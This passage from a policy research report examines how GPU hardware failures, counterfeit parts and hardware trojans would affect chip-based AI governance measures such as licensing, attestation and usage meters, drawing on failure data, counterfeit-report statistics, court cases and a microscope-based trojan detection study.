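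The A100 figure overstates the number of separate breakdowns, because many of the 3,857 errors were probably repeated messages from GPUs that had already stopped working. Cui and colleagues found that a GSP error almost always led to another one or left the GPU unusable. Only 31 user jobs on Delta encountered a GSP timeout, and all 31 failed. About 99% of the errors came without an earlier error as a warning. Recovery required resetting the GPU or rebooting the machine, and one machine was out of service for 23 hours.

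Cui and colleagues attribute GSP errors to firmware bugs or demanding workloads, and the lower rate on H100s to better drivers and closer integration of the GPU with the CPU. Delta's H100s share a module with a CPU, which ordinary H100s do not. But Meta's ordinary H100s had a similarly low rate, so closer integration is probably not the main reason. Better firmware and drivers are a more likely reason, and a new governance processor would not have had years of such fixes. At Delta's H100 rate, a fleet of one million GPUs would have about 12,000 errors a year, or 34 a day. At the A100 rate, it would produce nearly 10,000 log entries a day.

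Between the same two generations, memory errors that the hardware could not correct became 3.2 times as frequent per GPU, reaching one in about 89,000 GPU-hours on the H100s. This comparison rests on only 58 errors in total. Cui and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the H100's larger memory. A usage meter that kept its running total in the GPU's main memory would share this problem, while one with its own small store on the chip would not.

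### What the owner and the regulator would see

Of the possible outcomes, the Delta data best describe a chip that stops responding. This can happen to security chips too. Dell's support page *PowerEdge* describes servers whose main board lost contact with a previously working Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip that stores keys and signs records of the software a machine has started. As of February 2023, Dell had seen the fault in only one generation of its servers, which suggests a shared weakness rather than scattered defects.

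The same fault can lock out the owner. If a server with a silent TPM uses secure boot, its operating system may not fully start. Mitra and colleagues warn that a defective chip can corrupt security keys and make data and services inaccessible. Similarly, a licensed AI chip would reject every new license if a defect changed one bit of the license issuer's public key. Nobody can rewrite that key, so the owner would have to replace the chip.

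When a chip attests to its firmware, a defect is more likely to cause a false alarm than a false pass. The chip computes a fingerprint of the firmware, typically 256 bits long, which changes completely if even one bit of the firmware changes. If a defect disturbs the calculation of the fingerprint or the signature, the result almost certainly won't match the expected one, and the chip fails the check. Altered firmware would pass by accident only if the error produced exactly the right fingerprint, which has a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance.

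Healthy machines also fail attestation for ordinary reasons. Broadcom's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) attestation fails due to larger RSA key blobs* describes alarms on servers whose TPMs used larger key data than the software could handle. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates caused machines to fail attestation.

Usage meters have no such protection, because the chip signs whatever total the meter holds. In a binary counter, an error in the lowest digit changes the total by one operation. An error in the 80th digit changes it by about 6 × 10²³, or 6% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A regulator could reject totals that exceed the chip's top speed multiplied by its hours in service, but a moderate undercount would look normal. Errors inside a chip can be large. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar,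 Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty server at Meta that made 32 neighboring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model jump by more than ten million.

The last outcome is a control that stops working without anyone noticing. No published data cover it, and the usual ways of finding defects would miss it. Crashes and similar events exposed many of Google's defective machines, but a chip that no longer enforces a limit doesn't crash. Someone would have to test the control, for example by giving the chip an expired license and checking that it refuses to run.

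Operators may also turn controls off to avoid breakdowns. Cui and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud division recommended disabling the GSP to improve stability, and NVIDIA's driver has a setting that does this. A governance feature with such a setting would be easy to disable, and many users would have an innocent reason to do so. Without the setting, customers would have to put up with every firmware bug until the maker fixed it.

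### Broken or tampered with?

Google's experience with returned chips suggests that even a cooperative owner often can't prove that a chip is broken. The company sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the vendors for detailed analysis. It doesn't choose them at random but picks cases that seem worth the effort. Mitra and colleagues report the results:

| Result of the vendor's analysis | Share of returned chips |
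|---|---|
| Vendor could not reproduce any fault | 36% |
| Chip failed tests that it had passed when new | 29% |
| Vendor's tests had missed the defect, and the vendor added a test for it | 18% |
| Vendor's tests had missed the defect, and the vendor has no working test yet | 10% |
| Chip suffered damage on its way to the vendor | 7% |

Mitra and colleagues give several reasons for the 36%. Vendors often can't run the customer's full workload, for logistical, technical and legal reasons, so they rerun their own factory tests under a wider range of conditions. Defective chips often pass these tests, and conditions harsh enough to make them fail can also make healthy chips fail. Some chips had a design bug instead of a manufacturing defect. Others may have been healthy, because Google can't always tell which chip in a group is at fault and sometimes sends them all. Diagnosis takes many engineers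 several months and often fails.

An inspector would have trouble with both the 36% of returned chips in which the vendor found no fault and the 7% that were damaged. A chip with no fault found may have a defect that appears only under certain conditions, or its owner may have invented the breakdown. A damaged chip may have been handled roughly, or someone may have tried to open it. These two groups make up 43% of the returned chips even though Google and its vendors both wanted to find the cause, and an owner under suspicion might not want it found. The percentages would differ for governance cases, though, because a completely dead chip is easier to confirm than one that miscalculates once a month.

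Logs help, but Delta's operators recorded 36 cases in which a machine locked up without the driver first logging the error. Meta's engineers traced 37 training interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and Salpekar and colleagues report that the investigations took between several hours and several days. Meta had full access to the hardware, software and training data, which a regulator would rarely have.

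Microsoft and Google avoid the problem by treating every failure as suspect. Microsoft disconnects a machine that fails from the network and investigates before reconnecting it. Google automatically reinstalls the machine's software and keeps customers' work off it until it passes. Both companies own the machines and have many others to use in the meantime. A small firm that rents out 500 GPUs would find the same treatment much more expensive, and it might dispute the result.

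Comparing the number of silent chips each owner has can help even when examining a single chip does not. If 0.5% of chips break and stop responding, an owner of 10,000 should have about 50 silent chips, give or take 14. An owner of the same size with 100 silent chips would stand out, although a bad production batch could explain it. The comparison is much weaker for small owners. An owner of 100 chips would usually have no silent chips or one, but about 9% of such owners would have two or more by chance.

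### How many alarms would be true?

The value of an alarm depends on how common smuggling is. Suppose a regulator monitors one million chips, and 5,000 compliant ones have fallen silent because of defects. If smugglers have diverted another 1,000 chips (0.1% of the fleet) and these are silent too, only 17% of the 6,000 silent chips were diverted. With 10,000 diverted chips (1%), the share is 67%, and with 100,000 (10%), it is 95%.

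If the rule switched off every silent chip's license, five compliant chips would lose their licenses for each diverted one in the 0.1% case. All three cases produce 5,000 false alarms, so a regulator who knew only that number could not tell whether a typical alarm was right.

The calculation assumes that every diverted chip stops responding. If a smuggler kept some of them responding, fewer of the unresponsive chips would be diverted ones. The calculation also assumes that no diverted chip is among the 5,000 broken ones and that compliant chips stop responding only because of defects.

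The 5,000 figure is an upper limit on the number of chips silenced by factory defects, and the true number is probably much lower. The example applies Google's lifetime estimate of 0.5% to a million chips and assumes that all the defective chips are silent at the same time, with none replaced. It also assumes that every defect silences the governance feature, but many defects only cause occasional crashes or wrong results.

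Other breakdowns could push the total above 5,000. Delta replaced four of its 448 A100s (0.9%) in two and a half years because they no longer started, and two of its 608 H100s in five months because of memory failures. Six GPUs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a limit on factory defects doesn't limit the total number of silent chips. Network outages and faulty updates could add many more for short periods.

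The next table varies the number of silent compliant chips. That number would be 500 if one defect in ten silenced the feature, and 50,000 if a bad update silenced 5% of the fleet.

| Diverted chips | True cases if 500 compliant chips are silent | If 5,000 are silent | If 50,000 are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 95% | 67% | 17% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 99.5% | 95% | 67% |

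A tenfold drop in silent compliant chips improves the reliability of alarms as much as a tenfold rise in smuggling would. Regulators can't choose how much smuggling there is, but they can reduce the number of compliant chips that count as silent.

### Repeat checks, grace periods, appeals and replacement records

Repeat checks filter out most temporary failures. Cui and colleagues estimate that a Delta machine with H100s is available 99.3% of the time, cautiously assuming that every critical GPU error takes the machine down. At that rate, a single check of one million chips would find about 7,000 unavailable, more than the 5,000 in the example. Machines returned to service after an average of 2.2 hours. If the regulator checked again a week later and the outages were unrelated, only about 49 chips would miss both checks. Chips can also miss a check for many reasons unrelated to the chip itself.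 In the training run that Salpekar and colleagues describe, maintenance, reboots and faulty network switches or cables caused about one interruption in six.

Repeat checks also give a diverted chip more chances to pass. If it has a 10% chance of passing any one check, a rule that accepts one pass in three attempts raises that chance to 27%. Requiring several passes would lower it but bring back many of the false alarms. Repeat checks can also miss intermittent faults, because a faulty chip may pass the second check.

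A grace period gives the owner time to repair a chip before any penalty applies. It would help most when machines are new, since Delta's critical errors were about ten times as frequent during initial testing as in normal operation. It would also protect owners from bad updates, as long as the maker fixed them in time. But a smuggler gets the same grace period. If it lasts 30 days, a diverted chip can run for a month before its license stops, and the regulator starts looking for it a month late.

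Regulators could also suspend penalties when many chips fail together. Google similarly stops its own update rollouts automatically if attestation failures rise, and engineers then either reverse the update or release a fix. But chips that smugglers diverted during a suspension would be harder to spot among the thousands of failures.

Outages in the checking service itself are easier to prevent. Google stores each machine's signed list of expected hardware and software on the machine, and keeps the verification keys and the list of revoked credentials on the computer that does the checking. No outside service has to be online during a check. The drawback is that the checker's list of revoked credentials may be slightly out of date.

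Appeals would let an owner argue that a silent chip is broken. The regulator's workload would depend on which failures count. If 5,000 chips in a million failed from factory defects over five years, the regulator would receive about three cases a day. Counting all breakdowns would produce many more. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, call a 0.01% failure rate "a daily guarantee" for operators with 10,000 GPUs or more. If that is a daily rate, a million chips would produce about 100 cases a day.

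Many appeals would end without a clear answer, so the rule needs a default. If the regulator believes the owner whenever the vendor finds no fault, smugglers can claim that their chips broke. If it does not, some owners will lose the use of chips they never misused. As a compromise, the regulator could accept a few unexplained failures from each owner and investigate only owners whose failures exceed the normal rate. This would let small diversions through, especially if a smuggler spread them across many owners.

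With replacement records, the owner hands over the dead chip, the maker records its identity and the regulator takes it off the list. The cause of the failure then matters much less, because a smuggler who has shipped a chip abroad can't hand it over. The records do little against tampering, since an owner who has disabled a limit still has the chip to hand over. Owners who handle secret data may also have rules against letting hardware leave the building.

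The records must also be accurate. Google's list for each machine includes the unique identity of every root of trust in it, so a repaired machine with a new part would fail attestation if nobody updated the list. Google's system updates the list as part of the repair, but a regulator would need thousands of companies to report every swap correctly. A dead chip also can't sign a statement about its identity, so the maker would have to rely on its printed serial number, which a counterfeiter can copy.

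## How often do counterfeit or substituted parts enter the supply chain?

Nobody appears to have published a rate of counterfeits per million parts shipped, for AI chips or for electronics in general. The main public count, 748 suspicious parts in 2025, comes from voluntary reports, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Most known fakes came through sellers the makers had not approved, and they were far more often consumer products or the parts around a processor than AI accelerators.

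### The kinds of counterfeit

Counterfeiting generally means misrepresenting a part's identity or pedigree, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012). A working chip from a respected maker can therefore be counterfeit if it is sold under a false description.

Remarked chips carry a false label, printed in place of the original so that a slow chip passes for a fast one or an old chip for a new one. Recycled chips come from scrapped equipment but are sold as unused. Overproduced chips are extras that the genuine factory makes beyond the designer's order and sells itself, perhaps without the final tests. Cloned chips are copies that another company makes from a stolen or reconstructed design.

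One chip can fit several of these descriptions. GAO bought amplifier chips that had false markings as well as scratches and reconditioned contacts from earlier use. With memory prices soaring, some new phones contain memory chips recovered from old ones (Moon, 2026, *How bad is the memory crunch?*), but a reused chip is counterfeit only when a seller passes it off as new.

The risk depends heavily on where a company buys its parts. Authorized distributors buy directly from the maker under contract and can document each part's path. The open market consists of brokers and independent distributors who trade surplus and returned parts, often without records that go back to the maker. Buyers turn to it when the maker has stopped producing a part, the wait is too long or the price is lower there. Export controls add buyers who cannot get the part legally.

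### What ERAI counts

ERAI, an American company, collects reports of counterfeit and substandard electronic parts and publishes the details without naming who reported them. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counts 748 parts for the year, 29.1% fewer than in 2024. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* counts 1,055 parts, including a batch of 248 counterfeit fan assemblies that the US government reported in May 2024. That batch accounts for most of the drop. Without it, the count fell by about 7%.

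Of the 748 parts, ERAI classed 55% as suspect counterfeit and another 13.5% as both suspect counterfeit and nonconforming, about 515 in total. The remaining 31% were only nonconforming, meaning they failed to meet their specification without clear signs of fraud. Some of those may have ordinary manufacturing defects. Others may be counterfeits that nobody examined closely, because ERAI cannot call a part counterfeit when the only evidence is a failed electrical test.

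Obsolete parts made up 60% of the reports, as expected, because buyers can find them only on the open market. Another 36% concerned parts still in active production. That figure does not show that authorized distributors sold the suspected fakes, since the buyers probably went elsewhere to save time or money.

A chip can be counterfeit and still work. Of the suspect counterfeits, 24% passed electrical testing, 12% failed, and the reports on the rest gave no electrical result, so two-thirds of those with a result passed. The true share could be higher, because, as Akhoundov notes, companies often leave successful tests out of their reports. It could also be lower, because a counterfeit that fails an electrical test and isn't examined further is classed as nonconforming instead. Either way, testing whether a chip works is a poor way to determine who made it, even with the factory-style tests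 that catch manufacturing defects.

The yearly total depends on who chooses to report. Multiplying ERAI's percentages by its totals gives these approximate numbers:

| Who reported | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test laboratories | 394 | 241 |
| Independent distributors | 336 | 361 |
| Manufacturers of chips, boards or equipment | 61 | 143 |
| US government (the fans) | 248 | – |
| Others | 16 | 3 |

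Reports from laboratories fell by about 150 while those from manufacturers more than doubled. The number of fakes may have changed, but the same shifts could occur if a laboratory lost a few large customers or a manufacturer started reporting. The companies that design and make the chips submitted only 4% of the 2025 reports, although they know best what a genuine part looks like.

### Why the counts are not a rate

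ERAI's figures can't be used to calculate a counterfeit rate. The annual reports do not give the number of physical chips behind each entry, and nobody knows how many parts the reporting companies inspected without finding a problem. Dividing ERAI's 748 entries by the roughly one trillion semiconductor parts the industry ships each year gives less than one counterfeit per billion parts. That is implausibly low, because most buyers never check for counterfeits and most of those who find one have no obligation to tell ERAI.

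The missing denominator also undermines comparisons within the data. In 2024, easily available active parts appeared in the reports more than twice as often as active parts with long delivery times. Akhoundov takes this as a hint that scarcity matters less than people assume. But if easily available parts outnumbered scarce ones by ten to one, each scarce part would have been about five times as likely to be reported.

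Other evidence suggests that scarcity does lead to more fakes. ERAI reported 165 capacitors during the capacitor shortage of 2019 and only six in 2024. The current shortage of memory chips is therefore a reason to expect more fakes. The University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) describes a June 2026 conference with a panel on the return of rationed components and long waits.

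### Two older cases

Between August 2011 and February 2012, GAO investigators used a fictitious company to join two online platforms that sell hard-to-find military-grade parts, while a third platform turned them down. The investigators bought 16 parts, and none was legitimate.

The design explains much of this result. Four orders used part numbers that do not exist, and five asked for chips dated after the maker had stopped producing them, so no seller could have filled those nine orders honestly. The other seven were for real but obsolete or rare parts, and an independent laboratory judged all seven to be suspect counterfeits. Investigators had chosen among the cheapest offers, and every part they bought came from a vendor in China. GAO warns that the sample cannot be used to estimate how common counterfeiting is. The purchases do show that the platforms did little to check buyers, since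 neither of the two that admitted the fake company contacted its references. They also show that a single test can miss a suspect part. Two voltage regulators each failed three of the laboratory's seven analyses, and a buyer who relied on one of the others might have accepted them.

The second case involved finished equipment. According to the Justice Department's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), Onur Aksoy of Miami ran at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay. They imported tens of thousands of altered networking devices from China and Hong Kong under the Cisco brand. Most were older or cheaper models, some discarded, that counterfeiters had modified to pass as new and more expensive ones. The business took in over $100 million. Customers included hospitals and schools, and investigators found the devices in classified information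 systems and in systems that supported F-15 and F-22 fighter jets.

Enforcement was slow. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent Aksoy seven letters telling him to stop, but agents still found 1,156 counterfeit devices in his warehouse in July 2021.

This case is also the closest precedent for a governance feature on a counterfeit product. Cisco's software checked whether the hardware was genuine and the license valid, but the counterfeiters often added components that defeated these checks. Many devices then failed or malfunctioned, which caused problems for customers but did not reliably reveal the fraud.

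### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent reports of counterfeit or substituted computer hardware mostly concern memory, power chips and consumer graphics cards. They describe individual incidents, often known only from a seller or buyer, and none includes a rate.

Counterfeiting is most active in memory chips. Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built* describes small phone and laptop makers that now test incoming memory chips for fakes, as AI data centers absorb supply and buyers compete for the rest. The chief executive of SK Hynix, a large memory maker, expects the shortage to last until 2030. Hardware Compass' *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (2026) reports on a buyer who paid for a current Kingston DDR5 module and found older DDR4 chips with false markings under its metal cover. The module did not work at all, which made the fraud easy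 to notice.

Cloned modules may be harder to spot. Two module makers, G.Skill and V-Color, confirmed in June 2026 that fake DDR5 modules were circulating in China (黑白, 2026, *DDR5假货国内泛滥！马甲、PCB全复刻*). V-Color said the copies of its products had identical-looking circuit boards and heat sinks, but it had not obtained one and could not say which memory chips were inside. It had received no related repair requests.

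Counterfeit power chips are more relevant to data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Police bust chip counterfeiting outfit in China* reports that in 2025 police in Shenzhen broke up a ring that allegedly collected discarded chips and relabeled them as Infineon and Texas Instruments products. Both companies make chips that regulate power on graphics cards and motherboards. The ring sold to other businesses, so a reputable manufacturer could have unknowingly built the fakes into its products. The reported targets were the car and industrial-control industries, and nobody has shown that any of the chips reached an AI server.

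Fake graphics cards are common in the consumer market. Chinese authorities have seized more than 40,000 NVIDIA cards relabeled as newer models. Fakes of the RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, range from crude to skilled. A Chinese hardware dealer said he had bought cards with plastic in place of the processor and no memory (TechSpot, *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies*, 2026). *RTX 4090 fakes reach new heights!* (Rocky, 2026) describes another fake that a repair channel called the most powerful scam it had seen.

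Most of the evidence on data-center accelerators concerns genuine products that were altered or rebuilt. Workshops in Shenzhen repair H100 and A100 accelerators, which the United States bars from export to China, for up to $2,800 a card, according to Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China*. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found repair shops that salvage components from dead boards of banned GPUs. In the thread *GPU authenticity* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a buyer suspected that his H100 cards were counterfeit or refurbished because a warranty sticker covered one of the screws. The cards otherwise looked fine, and he could not confirm his suspicion from the outside.

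The largest known substitution targeted inspectors rather than buyers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers containing advanced GPUs to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the group filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, put labels and serial-number stickers on them, showed them to the server maker's auditors, and later used some of them to try to pass a government inspection. One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending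 AI servers to China*, 2026). In another smuggling case, investigators allege that warehouse workers put a fake company name on genuine NVIDIA chips, according to The Wire China.

### Are AI accelerators harder to counterfeit?

Global semiconductor sales rose by about 26% in 2025, while ERAI's count fell. Akhoundov's possible explanation is that about 35% of the growth came from high-end AI components, which he considers harder to counterfeit because they are complex and regulated.

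This could explain only part of the gap. The other 65% of the growth would still have raised total sales by about 17%, but reports, excluding the fans, fell by 7%. Price increases may account for some of the difference, because sales measured in dollars can rise without more chips being sold. Fewer laboratory reports could also account for some of it.

The argument that complex chips are hard to counterfeit is convincing for complete copies. A power regulator has a simple job, and a cheap substitute may do it for months. A cloned accelerator would need tens of billions of transistors made by one of the few advanced foundries, and it would have to run NVIDIA's software. A buyer who received a relabeled gaming card would notice its missing memory or low speed as soon as a large job started. There appears to be no public case of a working clone of a data-center accelerator.

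The argument from regulation is weaker. Export controls make authorized sales better documented, but they also push banned buyers toward brokers and repair shops, where nobody can trace a part to its maker. High prices also reward fraud. The accelerators that a regulator most wants to find are therefore probably the most likely to contain used, salvaged or substituted parts.

ERAI would also be slow to notice fake accelerators. Independent distributors and test laboratories submitted 80% of its reports in 2025, but the largest AI companies have little reason to use them because these companies buy directly from chip and server makers. The data-center brands Super Micro and Barefoot Networks (which designed chips for network switches) both appeared in the reports for the first time in 2025. ERAI does not say which of their products were involved or whether those were counterfeit or merely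 defective.

### What a device identity proves

A cryptographic device identity lets a buyer check the chip itself instead of its label. Each chip has a built-in key, which also signs attestations, and the maker issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to that chip. An older chip with a new label still has its old key, and a clone has no certified key.

Attestation requires a working machine. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does not attest H100s, but the chips' confidential-computing mode does, and the reply in *GPU authenticity* recommends it to the worried buyer. He would have to switch the GPU into that mode, install it in a server with a suitable Intel or AMD processor, and set up special virtual-machine software. Passing would show that the chip is genuine "to a degree of certainty". An inspector with a warehouse of boxed servers could not do this quickly. But switching on even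 a small sample and requesting signatures would have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case, because they could not have produced any.

| What arrives | Does an identity check expose it? |
|---|---|
| Older GPU with a newer label | Yes |
| Cloned GPU without a certified key | Yes |
| Non-working replica | Yes, because it cannot answer |
| Overproduced GPU | Only if the maker, not the factory, controls the keys and certificates |
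| Used GPU sold as new | No, unless the maker has a record of the earlier sale |
| Genuine GPU moved to a rebuilt board | Usually not |
| Genuine GPU surrounded by counterfeit parts | No |

A used GPU that passes is not necessarily a problem for governance, because a license or location rule applies to the chip whether it is new or used, and the maker's certificate still identifies it. A rebuilt board matters more if part of the mechanism is on the board, such as a sensor that detects tampering or a memory chip that holds firmware.

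The last row of the table shows the largest gap. Power regulators and ordinary memory modules generally have no secret key, so a buyer cannot verify them cryptographically. The baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that operators use to monitor and restart a server, may have its own identity, but a check of the GPU does not cover it. Google's signed list for each machine covers other chips with keys but not parts without them. For those parts, a buyer depends on purchase records and physical inspection. Speakers at the Maryland conference similarly emphasized that testing has to go together with traceability and documentation.

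Boards also contain so many parts that a very low counterfeit rate can affect many machines. Suppose a board has 500 components and one component in 100,000 is counterfeit. If the fakes were spread at random, about 0.5% of boards (5,000 per million) would contain at least one, which happens to equal Google's estimate for defective processors that escape the factory. The one-in-100,000 rate is only an illustration. Real fakes arrive in batches, so one manufacturer's boards might contain thousands while another's contain none.

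Most of these parts would not directly affect a governance feature, because counterfeiters have no reason to target one, unlike someone who plants a hidden change in a circuit. The parts are more likely to cause a breakdown. If a relabeled power chip fails after eight months, the accelerator stops responding, and a bad batch could cause many of one owner's accelerators to stop responding within a short time.

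## Have hardware trojans been found, and how well can they be detected?

No public source confirms that anyone has inserted a hardware trojan into a chip at a foundry. The best-documented hidden features are secret access keys in contactless cards, probably put there by the cards' designers. In the main public test of detection, researchers compared chips with their design files and found 37 of 40 changes. All three misses were on the newest chip, which was made with a process from around 2010, far older than those used for current AI accelerators.

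### What counts as a trojan

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity agency, lists leaked information, denial of service and reduced reliability among the possible effects. In a governance feature, a trojan could stop a usage limit from working, leak the keys in the root of trust, or give an outsider a secret off-switch.

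The checks that expose counterfeits would probably miss a hardware trojan in a genuine chip. The chip has a certified key, so it passes an identity check, and its firmware is unchanged, so it passes attestation too. Factory tests look for accidental defects, and Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a trojan active only under rare conditions can pass any realistic test of the chip's functions.

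Researchers often use "trojan" only for changes made without the designer's knowledge, and "backdoor" for secret access features that the designer includes. Both may pose the same risk to customers. But inspectors who compare a chip with its design files can find only changes made after the design was finished.

| Stage | Who could make the change | Would comparing the chip with its design files reveal it? |
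|---|---|---|
| Design | Employees, or suppliers of ready-made blocks and design software | No, because the files already contain it |
| Layout by an outside company | That company's staff | Only if the owner checks the layout against the original design |
| Transfer to the foundry and manufacturing | Foundry staff, or someone who intercepts the files | Yes, if the change is visible |
| Packaging and board assembly | Staff of the assembly company | No, inspectors would also have to examine the package and board |

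According to *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), changes made at the foundry are much harder to detect than earlier ones because every chip comes from the same untrusted source and nobody has a chip known to be clean for comparison. Dorschel and colleagues argue that one person with access to the files could make such a change without the foundry as a whole being involved.

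### Confirmed, disputed and alleged cases

The confirmed backdoors are in contactless cards, such as hotel key cards. In 2024 Quarkslab, a French security company, examined a card chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. It found an undocumented key that works on every card of that model. Anyone who knows the key and has the card for a few minutes can recover all the secret keys its owner has set. A second key works on Fudan's previous model and on some old cards from the European makers NXP and Infineon. Quarkslab found the Fudan chips in hotels across the United States, Europe and India, and thinks many customers don't know whose chips they bought.

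The backdoors are well established, because other researchers can check them on any card. It is less clear who added them and why. Each key works on whole product lines, so a foundry employee is unlikely to have added them. The designers may have wanted access for testing, or copied the feature from an older chip. The backdoors are a common-cause failure, because a single key exposes every card of the model.

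The best-known report of tampering with servers remains disputed. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that China had planted tiny chips on motherboards from Supermicro, the server maker in the smuggling case above, to steal data. *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* (Fleishman, 2018) notes that the article relied on anonymous sources in companies and the US government. An outside firm that Supermicro hired examined a variety of its motherboards and found nothing malicious.

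Supermicro adds that no customer or government agency has ever told it of such a chip. It also cites on-the-record statements from the US secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, who both said they had seen no evidence for the story, and from Apple's chief executive, who called it a lie. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, according to Mott's *Supermicro*.

The denials are stronger evidence than the allegation, since they come from named officials and nobody appears to have publicly produced one of the chips. The audit alone would not settle the matter, because Supermicro paid for it and testing a sample of boards cannot rule out tampering with others, particularly if an attacker targeted only a few customers. Even if the story were true, the attack would have used an extra part on a circuit board, not a change inside a processor.

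The one official accusation against an AI chip came from China, whose internet regulator summoned NVIDIA on July 31, 2025 over the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA sells there. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator worried that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and that it demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions that some US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips.

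Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control. No technical evidence for the allegation appears to be public. Outsiders can't fully verify the denial because NVIDIA does not publish the chip's complete design.

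NVIDIA then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that such features should not exist, because a hard-wired off-switch is a permanent flaw that would help hackers. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in official access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, since customers may avoid chips that a foreign government can disable. But the Fudan cards support its point that a shared secret can put every device at risk.

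NVIDIA contrasts hard-wired controls with optional software that customers knowingly use. That distinction is now less clear because the company will require some foreign customers to run its monitoring tool, although the tool cannot switch a chip off.

The H20 dispute suggests a drawback of hardware-enabled governance. If a government openly demands location checks, other governments will find it easier to believe that secret ones already exist. Comparing an H20 with its design files would not settle such a dispute, since the alleged feature would presumably be in the files too.

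Hardware trojans work in laboratory tests. For *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) had a 65-nanometer test chip made with four altered encryption circuits, which leaked their secret keys in every sample tested. Perez and Pagliarini note that very few researchers have shown a trojan working in a manufactured chip. Such experiments prove that the attack is possible but don't show how often anyone tries it.

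### What the lack of confirmed cases means

Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in the wild, and no confirmed foundry case appears to have become public since. This is reasonable evidence against trojans that often cause visible failures in common chips, because somebody would probably have traced such a failure to a trojan by now.

A lack of public reports is much weaker evidence against trojans that stay inactive than against active ones, because a well-made trojan may do nothing noticeable until someone activates it. Finding one by microscope destroys the chip, and few laboratories have the equipment. A company or intelligence agency that found a trojan might also prefer to keep it secret.

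Published research has barely examined the chips that matter most for AI governance. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on reconstructing the circuits of finished hardware. Only four cover chips made on processes of 22 nanometers or below, which the industry introduced around 2012, and none covers the newest type of transistor. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes. Agencies and specialist firms may be able to do more than the published work suggests, because the equipment costs millions of dollars and is used mostly for national security and supply-chain checks.

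There are also reasons to think foundry trojans are rare. A foundry caught altering a customer's chips could lose much of its business, and an attacker may find it easier to exploit a mistake in firmware. But these are arguments about motives, and a government that pressured a foundry might not care whether the foundry lost customers.

### The Bochum test

The most useful evidence on detection comes from a study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and their partners. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* examined four chips made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes. These numbers are names for manufacturing generations, and smaller ones are newer.

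The test concerned standard cells, small ready-made groups of transistors that each perform a simple function, such as combining two signals. Designers build most of a chip's logic from a library of a few hundred cell types. They fill the gaps with filler cells, which compute nothing.

The chips already existed, so the researchers could not add trojans to them. Instead, one group, the red team, changed the design files, which produces the same kind of mismatch between design and chip. For example, if a chip contains an AND cell and the red team edits the file to list an OR cell there, inspectors see the same mismatch as if the designer had ordered an OR cell and the foundry had made an AND cell.

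The red team made ten changes to each chip, 40 in all. Four of the ten involved filler cells and six involved working cells, according to *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues present the public data. The filler-cell changes imitate an attacker who adds logic in an empty space, and the others imitate an attacker who replaces existing logic. A separate blue team searched for the changes without knowing where they were.

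The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip until the layer containing the cells was visible, then took thousands of overlapping images of it with an electron microscope. Software joined the images, aligned them with the design file and cropped out the image of each cell. Where the file listed a filler cell, the software looked for vias, the tiny vertical connections that only working cells have. It compared each working cell with a reference image of the same type and flagged those that looked different.

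| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False flags | False flags per million cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 300 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 11 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 245 |
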